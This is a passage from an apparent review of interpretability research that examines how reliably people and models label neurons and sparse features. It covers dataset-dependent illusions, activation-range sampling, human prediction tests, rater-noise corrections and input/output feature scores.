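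The size of the advantage for sparse features is uncertain for similar reasons. Their median score in the 2023 study was 12 out of 14, while random sparse features in the 2024 study averaged 53 out of 100. In the 2023 study, an author scored the features with a detailed rubric and skipped the nearly inactive ones. In the 2024 study, volunteers rated features from a different model on a single scale. The DECODE results, with about 45% of features classed as "noisy", are closer to the 2024 figure. Still, both direct comparisons found a large gap in favor of sparse features, even though they used different raters, models and questions. That is reasonable evidence that people find sparse features easier to describe than neurons, although it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to polysemanticity.

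Some researchers now ask people to perform a task instead of giving a rating. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) counts a sparse feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating examples from others, even without putting the pattern into words. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues use psychophysics, the experimental study of how people perceive controlled stimuli, to compare neurons with sparse features and similar directions in image models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues separate the ability to predict where a feature will be active in a new image from the ability to describe accurately what it represents. A single rating combines the two, though a person might have the first without the second.

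## Experiments that change the examples the labeller sees

A person who labels or rates a unit can judge it only by the examples shown. To find out how much the label or rating depends on those examples, researchers keep the unit fixed and change the examples. They either switch to a different dataset and take the examples that activate the unit most strongly, or sample from the full range of activations instead of only the highest. A meaning that looks clear in one set of examples often changes or becomes less clear in another.

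### One neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT's last layer represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

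Neuron 221 seems easy to label from the Quora questions, where its strongest examples ask about the meaning of particular songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, its strongest examples begin with a date and report an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, its strongest examples describe characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

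The network was the same for every collection of examples, so even if every labeller wrote "questions about song meanings" for the Quora examples, that label would still be wrong for the other collections.

### Patterns in 87 sets of sentences

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers judged 87 sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top examples for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top examples for a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons with arbitrary weights, so there is no reason to expect it to represent anything in particular. The rest contained sentences picked at random from one collection.

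Two of the six annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not which kind of set it was. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

| The ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
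| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns for random directions were also as strong as those for neurons. On average, they covered 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 5.1 for random sentences.

The last column shows how often only one of the two annotators found a pattern. Over all 87 sets, the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.48, assuming that the first and second annotators found patterns equally often. This is moderate agreement on whether a set had a pattern, but two annotators who both found one may still have described different patterns.

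Both annotators found a pattern in 42 of the 46 sets of top examples from the three factual collections, but in only 5 of the 12 sets from the novels. A researcher who had used only novels might therefore have judged BERT's neurons much harder to interpret than one who had used only Wikipedia.

Across the four collections, neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each, after the researchers merged descriptions that meant the same thing. With only 25 sets, this average must come from a small number of neurons. Some of the variety may also have come from within a single set, because annotators could record more than one pattern, and one annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions.

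### Three causes of the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: the datasets are narrow, BERT places similar sentences close together, and people see patterns that aren't there.

The first two work together. The ten northernmost houses in a country may all stand in one village, but "north" does not mean that village, and in another country the northernmost houses will be in a different one. Collections in BERT are like separate countries, because a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using the sentence's 768 numbers. Within a collection, sentences on the same subject cluster like houses in a village. The ten sentences furthest in almost any direction therefore tend to have something in common, but what they share differs between collections.

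The researchers distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept forms a cluster, and there is no direction in which it becomes steadily more common.

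Only a global concept justifies a label meant to hold for any text. To look for such concepts, the researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose at every step or fell at every step, for every neuron and 915 common words. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% passed.

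That is still more than the roughly 0.5% that would pass if the four results were unrelated, so BERT does have some global directions. Very common words, such as "can", "is" and "was", passed most often. The annotators had written labels like "military conflict" and "flirtation", so they mostly missed the global patterns.

The evidence for clustering is less direct. The researchers measured how similar a neuron's top sentences were to each other and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours anywhere in the collection. They scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns come mainly from clusters. But both scores are close to zero, so the result is better evidence that clustering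 contributes to the patterns than that it is their main cause.

Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. A single question about a line in the Dr. Dre song "Still D.R.E." was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Someone labelling many neurons would keep seeing the same sentences and might give unrelated neurons the same label. But unusual sentences don't explain the whole effect, because the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of questions.

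The third cause, annotator error, is visible in the random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of those sets, and one of the two did in another 38%. The six annotators also varied widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set on average.

### How much a clean set of examples proves

The result for random directions weakens the usual reason for trusting a label, which is that the top examples clearly belong together. Suppose that half of a model's units represent a concept and always show a pattern, while the other half behave like random directions and show one 82% of the time. If a unit shows a pattern, the probability that it represents a concept is

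$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.82} \approx 55\%.$$

The probability was 50% before anyone looked at the examples. A labeller who used random sentences as the comparison would replace 0.82 with 0.14 and get 88%. That comparison is wrong because it measures only how often people see patterns in unselected text, not how often an arbitrary direction selects sentences that really are alike.

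The ten sentences for a random direction usually do share a topic or a form, but it is a mistake to infer that the direction represents what they share.

How far this applies to other networks is uncertain. With 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the difference between 80% and 82% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so neurons could have had an advantage that the study missed. BERT's last layer is also a poor place to look for meaningful neurons, because no ReLU or similar function acts on each number separately. The researchers checked two earlier layers only informally. They labelled responses to whole sentences, while most recent labels describe responses to single tokens. They also did not test sparse features, whose directions are learned in training rather than chosen at random.

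Researchers can repeat the comparison on other models with little extra work by mixing random directions into the units that a labeller sees, without saying which are random. If the labeller also names most of the random directions, being able to name a unit is not evidence that it represents anything.

### One mixed corpus instead of several narrow ones

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, suggest that a varied dataset may avoid the illusion. They studied neurons in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia that strongly promote one particular next word, such as "go". For each neuron, they selected the 20 prompts that activated it most, out of 10,000 from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets they checked contained prompts from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, most often four. A pattern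 that appears in several kinds of text is less likely to be an accident of one of them.

They also chose neurons whose labels are less affected by the choice of example text. A label such as "promotes the word 'go'" depends on the neuron's output weights, which are the same for any text the model reads.

Mixing datasets does not always help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of a BERT neuron's top ten sentences in one collection with those in another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection had higher activations than any from the other, so a top ten taken from the pooled collections would have come entirely from one of them. Neo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and counted how many sources their top examples came from. A labeller can do the same and, if all the examples come from one source, take a separate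 top ten from each source.

They also acknowledge that they looked only at the highest activations. A varied corpus does not help the labeller find a second meaning that appears only at lower activations.

### Neurons and transcoder features on a sorting test

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published a comparison of neurons and transcoder features in which they tested how much the level of activation matters. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a wide, sparsely active approximation of one of a model's neuron layers. Attribution graphs are built with a variant called the cross-layer transcoder.

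Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used a sorting test from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Each trial has three steps:

1. A judge reads ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another.
2. The judge sees one more excerpt, which activates one of the two units.
3. The judge decides which unit it belongs to.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged 500 trials for each setting. The test measures whether a unit's examples have enough in common, and differ enough from another unit's, for a reader to recognise a new example without anyone writing a label. Anthropic cautioned that this is only one notion of interpretability.

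In one version, the researchers chose the ten excerpts with the highest activations. In the other, they sorted all the stored excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal-sized groups and drew one from each.

Neurons and transcoder features scored about the same when the excerpts shown were those with the highest activations, but neurons scored lower when the excerpts came from the whole activation range. With 500 trials per setting, chance alone could produce a gap of four to six percentage points, so the first result doesn't rule out a small difference. But the change between the two versions fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that many neurons look monosemantic only in their top examples. It also means that a comparison of neurons with learned features can end in a tie or favour the features, depending on which excerpts the researchers show.

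Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, such copies made up 7% of one transcoder's features but 53% of those active at a typical moment. This may be one reason the top examples look equally clear for neurons and transcoder features. A copy can still do better than the neuron over the whole range of activations, because a transcoder feature stays at zero below a threshold and so may leave out some of the neuron's weak responses.

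The test covered only part of the neurons' activation range, too. Most neurons have some activation on every token, so the researchers counted a neuron as active only when it was among the most strongly active in its layer, for example the top 64. They also treated positive and negative activations as separate units. The neurons did worse even though the test left out their weakest activations.

### What the top examples of a neuron leave out

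Another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows how much a neuron's top examples can miss. They took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the neuron that best separated each phrase from text containing only one of its words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best neuron in a layer averaged between 0.85 and 0.89.

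But the phrase appeared in the neuron's strongest example in 0.0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the best transcoder features, which scored between 0.96 and 0.99. A person who labelled the neurons from their strongest examples would almost never have mentioned the phrases those neurons help to detect. The phrase may still be the wrong label because, as the researchers note, the neuron may respond to something that tends to accompany it.

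They also looked at individual neurons in layer 22. One responds to the word "red", but also to "transparent", "display", "visible" and "redirect". To see whether other neurons also have distinct groups of activations, they picked 50 at random and sorted up to 4,096 of each neuron's strong activations into 16 groups, according to which other neurons were active at the time. A language model shown ten excerpts from each of two groups assigned a new excerpt to the correct group 93% of the time.

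This suggests that neurons score poorly across the spectrum partly because they have several recognisable meanings, not only because weak activations are noise. The evidence is limited because a monosemantic unit's activations might also form groups that are easy to tell apart. For example, a unit for "red" could be active in texts about fashion and in texts about chemistry.

### People also do worse further down

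*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* reports a systematic test of sparse features with people, which Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run. People tried to spot an "intruder", an excerpt that did not belong with the others. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Over 56 features, people succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating excerpts came from the highest tenths of the activation spectrum.

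Accuracy fell at lower activations but stayed well above chance, and above 75% for the clearest features. Weak activations therefore contain information people can use. The drop in accuracy also shows that sparse features have the same problem as neurons to some degree.

An informal test from 2026 shows that a label can fail after only a few examples. A language model labelled 40 random sparse features from Gemma 3 27B, using the five strongest examples of each. One label described instructional text about Redbubble, a website that prints users' designs on products. That feature's three strongest examples do discuss selling on Redbubble, but the fourth appears to come from the help page of an online honey shop, the seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian bandit. A second method had produced a broader label about online selling,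 which fits the honey shop but not the other two.

This is only one example, and probably not a typical one, because the creator picked the feature from among those whose two labels differed most. A machine wrote the labels, although a person who read only the first three examples might have written similar ones. When another model used the labels to recognise examples 6 to 15, its scores were close to chance for every labelling method. This may be because the labels were poor, but the scoring method may also have been at fault.

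### What wider sampling repairs, and what it costs

Showing the labeller more of the top examples is the simplest change, but it may help little. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the behaviour of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, using 10, 20 and 30 top prompts. The average quality scores were 0.571, 0.575 and 0.565 respectively. The extra prompts were also top-ranked, so they were probably similar to those already shown.

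Examples from the whole spectrum can reveal a second meaning below the top, but it matters how the spectrum is divided. For the unit $A + 0.5B$ from earlier, ten evenly spaced bands give about five examples of each concept. The equal-sized groups that Shabalin and Piotrowski used would give about one A and nine B, with roughly a one-in-three chance of no A at all. Evenly spaced bands better show what the unit responds to at each strength, while equal-sized groups better show what it usually responds to. A labeller who uses equal-sized groups should therefore also read a few top examples.

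Using several datasets protects against a different mistake, naming something that only one dataset contains. The test that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for single words would also work for a label. The labeller divides each dataset into five groups by activation and checks whether, in every dataset, the share of inputs that fit the label rises with each group from the lowest activation to the highest. With four datasets and 20 inputs from each group, one label requires 400 judgements. At five seconds each, they would take about 33 minutes, whereas the MILANNOTATIONS workers spent about 30 seconds on a neuron.

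Wider sampling also takes more computing and storage, because researchers have to keep examples from every level of activation, not just the highest. For their sorting tests, Shabalin and Piotrowski recorded activations on 10 million tokens, which took about 40 hours of processor time on a high-end AI chip. They could then reuse the recordings for every unit in the same model. The labeller's time is harder to reduce, because someone has to read the examples for each unit separately.

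Wider sampling makes labels harder to write. A labeller who sees only the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly can often settle on a phrase of two or three words. With examples from four datasets and ten levels of activation, the same labeller has to decide whether an example that doesn't fit is noise, a second meaning or a sign that the label is too narrow. Two labellers may decide differently, so wider sampling can lower agreement between them while making their labels more accurate.

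Even wide sampling cannot reveal the exceptions that feature absorption creates, because the unit is inactive on them. To find these exceptions, someone has to choose text without looking at the unit's activations, then use the label to predict how the unit will respond.

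## Tests of whether a label predicts activation on new inputs

An accurate label should let someone predict how the unit will respond to inputs that the labeller never saw. If the prediction fails, either the label is bad or the unit has no pattern that a short label could capture. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticises label-based tests for mixing up these two problems. Tests can avoid this by leaving out the label and asking people to predict responses to new inputs from examples of the unit's responses. The largest experiments of this kind use image models.

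### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Each unit was a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and its activation was the average over all positions. Participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

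The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by repeatedly changing pixels to push the unit's activation as high as possible. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. Supporters of synthetic images had expected them to show more precisely what a unit responds to, since a photograph also contains whatever else was nearby.

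A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of images. Accuracy with photographs rose from 73% when participants saw one strongly activating photograph to 91% when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. Three participants stressed that the weakly activating images had helped them decide, and a labeller who looks only at the top examples doesn't have that comparison. People who knew this kind of network did no better than laypeople.

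The 92% is close to the best that people could achieve, because Borowski and colleagues took both new photographs from the extreme ends of the activation spectrum. A correct choice also doesn't mean that the person could have written a label. The researchers were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

Participants did much worse when they had to judge which part of a photograph mattered to a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that activated a unit strongly and covered a different square of each. Covering one square reduced the activation as much as possible, and covering the other reduced it as little as possible. Crowdworkers judged which copy activated the unit more. They were right in about 67% of trials with either kind of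 reference image, and in 60% with none.

The reference images therefore added only about seven percentage points. This kind of test can also miss a label that is too broad. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, nearly all of its top photographs would show whole dogs, and someone who labelled it "dog" would still choose correctly between two photographs almost every time.

### Less extreme photographs

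Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine image models. About 30 people judged each unit, and accuracy with natural reference images was around 80% for every model. Larger models and more training data did not make the units easier to understand. Accuracy was lower for two of the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

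For two of the models, the researchers also made the test harder by keeping the same reference images but taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range, starting with the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even there, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. Moving to the 99th percentile is a large change because the collection has more than a million photographs, so over 10,000 of them activate the unit more strongly than one at that percentile does.

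A second meaning at lower activations could produce such a drop. In the earlier worked example, 1,100 inputs activate the unit $A + 0.5B$. An input at the 99th percentile of activation contains A, but one at the 85th percentile has about a 95% chance of containing B. A person whose reference images all show A can then only guess. Zimmermann and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because their units' activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump for the strongest ones. But a unit with two meanings need not have a separate bump. The activations of $A + 0.5B$ are spread evenly between 0 and 5, then much more thinly up to 10. The drop could also come from weak activations that follow no pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

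### A machine takes the same test

At the prices of the 2023 study, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity that other researchers had tuned to human judgements. For each new photograph $q$, a program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If the result is $\Delta(q)$, the probability of a correct choice is

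$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

Here $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that doesn't. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the researchers set the constant $\alpha$ using human answers for 5% of the units. A unit's score is its average $p$ over 20 trials.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. The researchers estimate that no measure could do much better than 0.82, because about 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how well people understand a unit. The scores also predicted results for untested units. In each of two models, the researchers picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and new participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

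With this method, they scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that models that classify images more accurately tend to have less interpretable units. However, the machine does the easy version of the task, which uses photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range. A unit with a dominant concept can therefore score high whatever it responds to at lower activations.

### Choosing photographs that test a label

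Crowd studies of written labels usually measure only recall, because the raters see only a unit's strongest inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues pointed this out in 2025, and their examples include a 2023 study that Oikarinen co-wrote.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation between a unit's activation and people's judgements of whether the label fits, across all 50,000 photographs in a collection. At 0.4 cents per judgement, three raters per photograph would cost $600 for one label, and a study of a few thousand units could cost about $1 million.

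A small random sample would be cheaper, but it may contain few or no examples of a rare concept. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average of products,

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the activation on photograph $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is the judgement, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The photographs with the largest products, positive or negative, affect the result most. The procedure has four steps:

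1. SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, guesses whether each photograph shows the concept.
2. A program multiplies this guess by the activation and draws photographs in proportion to the size of the product. It makes one draw in five at random from the whole collection.
3. Raters judge whether the label fits the photographs drawn.
4. The program weights each result by the photograph's chance in a purely random draw, divided by its actual chance. A photograph that was ten times as likely to appear counts one tenth as much.

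With the random draws, photographs that SigLIP misjudges can still appear, and no weight can exceed 5. Overall, the method needs about one-thirteenth as many photographs to reach the same accuracy.

How much work SigLIP saves depends on how well it recognises the concept. With 180 photographs per unit, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts that it could hardly detect, the error stayed at 27%. Units whose meaning is unfamiliar to SigLIP therefore still take a lot of work to check.

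### Raters who are often wrong

The crowdworkers in the study gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. These errors matter most for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 100 of 10,000 inputs, one rater will mark about 77 of those 100, but also about 2,277 of the 9,900 inputs that don't contain it, so only 3% of the marks are correct. Even if a unit responded equally to those 100 inputs and to nothing else, the correlation between its activation and the rater's marks would be only 0.13.

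Asking three people and taking the majority reduces the false marks to about 1,330, which still far outnumber the true ones. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the concept is to be present. If each rater errs with probability $\eta$ and $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

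The prior, $\beta$, is the probability before anyone has answered. The researchers either set it to 5% for every photograph or use SigLIP's estimate for that photograph. With three raters and an error rate of 23%, the results are:

| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Probability with a 5% prior | Probability with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | Yes | 15% | 77% |
| 1 | No | 2% | 23% |
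| 0 | No | 0.1% | 3% |

When a concept is rare, two votes out of three are weak evidence that it is present, but a majority vote counts them as a yes. In the example with 100 inputs, using these probabilities with a 5% prior would raise the perfect label's correlation from 0.21 with a majority vote to about 0.35.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but they can all make the same mistake when a label or photograph is ambiguous. Agreement in the main study was low, with a kappa of 0.27 for one model and 0.19 for the other. In an earlier check with ten units and simpler concepts, kappa was 0.40 among crowdworkers and 0.77 among three of the researchers. Better raters would evidently help, but some of the disagreement came from the labels, one of which was "Undetermined Selectivity".

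Using Bayes' rule cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Combining it with importance sampling reduces the cost for 1,000 labels by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. At that price, the researchers expected an error of 20% to 25% in each correlation, which is adequate for comparing averages but rough for judging a single label.

### The labels that predicted best

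The study compared five automatic labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. These are the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 5% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
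| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations did best throughout. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations. DnD and MAIA, which use language models to write more elaborate labels, focus on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and often produced labels that were too specific. This is consistent with the argument for reading examples from the whole range, although the methods also differ in other ways.

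The size of the win is less certain than it appears in the table. The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose labels, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. With the 5% prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either model.

Rater noise only partly explains why even the best scores are low. When SigLIP judged the photographs instead of crowdworkers, the best method still averaged only 0.24 and 0.30. The study did not include hand-written labels, but it tested MILAN, an automatic method that Hernandez and colleagues trained on the MILANNOTATIONS workers' descriptions. MILAN had the lowest scores in this automatic round, 0.09 and 0.02, so the researchers left it out of the crowd study. Its low scores may partly reflect the descriptions it imitates, which people wrote after seeing only the top 15 images, but MILAN may also have imitated them badly.

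### Whether neurons fire on everything their labels name

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpreted each label as a claim that a neuron is active on all the inputs that fit the label and on no others. GPT-4 had written the labels for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The researchers randomly chose 300 of the about 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 on an automatic test (the top 0.6% of all the neurons).

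To find inputs that fitted a label but left the neuron inactive, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put each in a sentence. To find inputs that activated the neuron but didn't fit the label, they searched a large text collection for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the sentences by hand and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

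The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the inputs they fired on fitted those labels. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

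These error rates do not apply directly to ordinary text, because a list of 20 colours gives "magenta" as much weight as "red", although "red" is far more common. The researchers also counted any activation above zero, so the share of activating inputs that fit the label might be higher for strong activations.

Labels with these errors could still score high on the automatic test, because it used only five top examples and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random passages include it is about 0.5%, so the mistake will probably go unnoticed unless someone deliberately tests "2001".

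The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise a label's concept from one or more neurons. Its F1 score was 0.60 using the labelled neuron alone and 0.29 using one random neuron. It scored 0.73 using the 16 neurons with the most similar labels and 0.69 using 16 random ones. Much of the information about a concept is therefore in neurons whose labels don't mention it. In a separate intervention test, the researchers found little evidence that the labelled neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest.

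### Five medical experts

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, reported far better predictions for sparse features from a medical search system. A language model had labelled each feature using the passages and search queries that activated it most strongly and two passages that didn't activate it. Five medical experts then read the label and a new passage and rated from 1 to 4 whether the feature would be active.

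The experts' average ratings correlated with the correct answers at 0.81. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.92, which means an activating passage received a higher rating than a non-activating one in 92% of possible pairs. The averaged ratings classified 27 of 30 passages correctly. The three errors were all activating passages that the experts expected not to activate the feature.

However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The autoencoder they examine most closely has 3,072 features, so 60 would be the top 2%. When a language model predicted activations from labels for a broader selection of that autoencoder's features, the average correlation was 0.44 on the collection used for training and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. The experts may have scored higher partly because they are better judges, but the selection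 alone should raise their score. Features with several meanings would also be less likely to make the top 60.

The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 27 correct answers out of 30 runs from about 74% to 97%. The experts made no false-positive errors in 15 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. Half of the passages in the test activated the feature, whereas a typical feature in the main autoencoder is active on about 2% of passages. With an 18% false-positive rate, someone using the labels on 1,000 ordinary passages would correctly identify about 17 activating passages and wrongly pick out about 176 others.

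### What prediction tests reveal about mixed units

None of these studies sorted units by their number of meanings before testing them, so their evidence about polysemantic units is indirect. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the units people found difficult often had diverse reference images, as a polysemantic unit would. But choosing between two images is a lenient test. For the unit $A + B$ from the earlier example, about one strongly activating input in 11 is an A, and nine reference images have a 42% chance of including no A. A participant would therefore be tested on a concept missing from the reference images in only about 4% of trials. A participant who guessed in those trials and answered the rest correctly would still be 98% accurate.

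Correlation over the whole dataset is much stricter. For the units in that example, a judge who makes no mistakes would give these scores:

| Unit | Label "A" | Label "B" | Label "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + 0.5B$ | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| $A + B$ | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| $A$ | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

"B" predicts the activations of $A + 0.5B$ considerably better than "A", the label its top examples suggest. For the monosemantic unit, "A" scores 0.87, which is below 1 only because the label doesn't specify how strong each activation will be. This test therefore distinguishes the two units, which can't be done from their top examples.

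In *Beyond Top Activations*, none of the ResNet-50 neurons had a very high score. The researchers suggest this is because the neurons activate frequently and respond to mixtures of concepts. One, for example, responded to both trains and invertebrates. In ViT-B-16, several neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

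## Tests of whether a label describes what the unit does in the network

A label can predict a unit's activations well and still be wrong about the unit's effect. A sparse feature has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it contributes to the network's internal state. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore treats each feature as a pair of directions, one for reading and one for writing. Top-activating examples show what the feature reads, but researchers have to look at the network's output to find out what it writes.

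### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the text it writes. For each feature, they use the model's output weights to list the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. The score is the resulting increase in

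$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One input feature, from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, is active on "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". The label "primary" therefore describes the feature's input but not its output. One output feature, from layer 22, promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Its input score is 0, so a labeller who read only the tokens that activate it would not find "hair" among them. When the feature was moderately amplified, the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

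Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late layers, and both were low in the middle layers. A feature with low scores may still have a role, because both scores depend on a list of single tokens, and many concepts have no such list.

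The distinction matters when choosing features by their labels to control a model. On a public benchmark, excluding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for producing it.

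### Three interventions

An intervention changes a unit's activation while the network is running. If the unit's activation is $z$ and it writes along the direction $d$, replacing $z$ with $z'$ changes the internal state $x$ to

$$x' = x + (z' - z)\,d.$$

Suppose that someone has labelled a unit "years", and that the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The three common interventions differ in the choice of $z'$:

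| Intervention | New activation $z'$ | Expected result if "years" describes the unit's role |
|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | 0 | The model gets worse at completing the sentence, but not at unrelated tasks |
| Steering | A fixed high value | Text on other subjects mentions years more often |
| Swapping | The unit's value on "The year after 2000 is" | The model answers "2001" |

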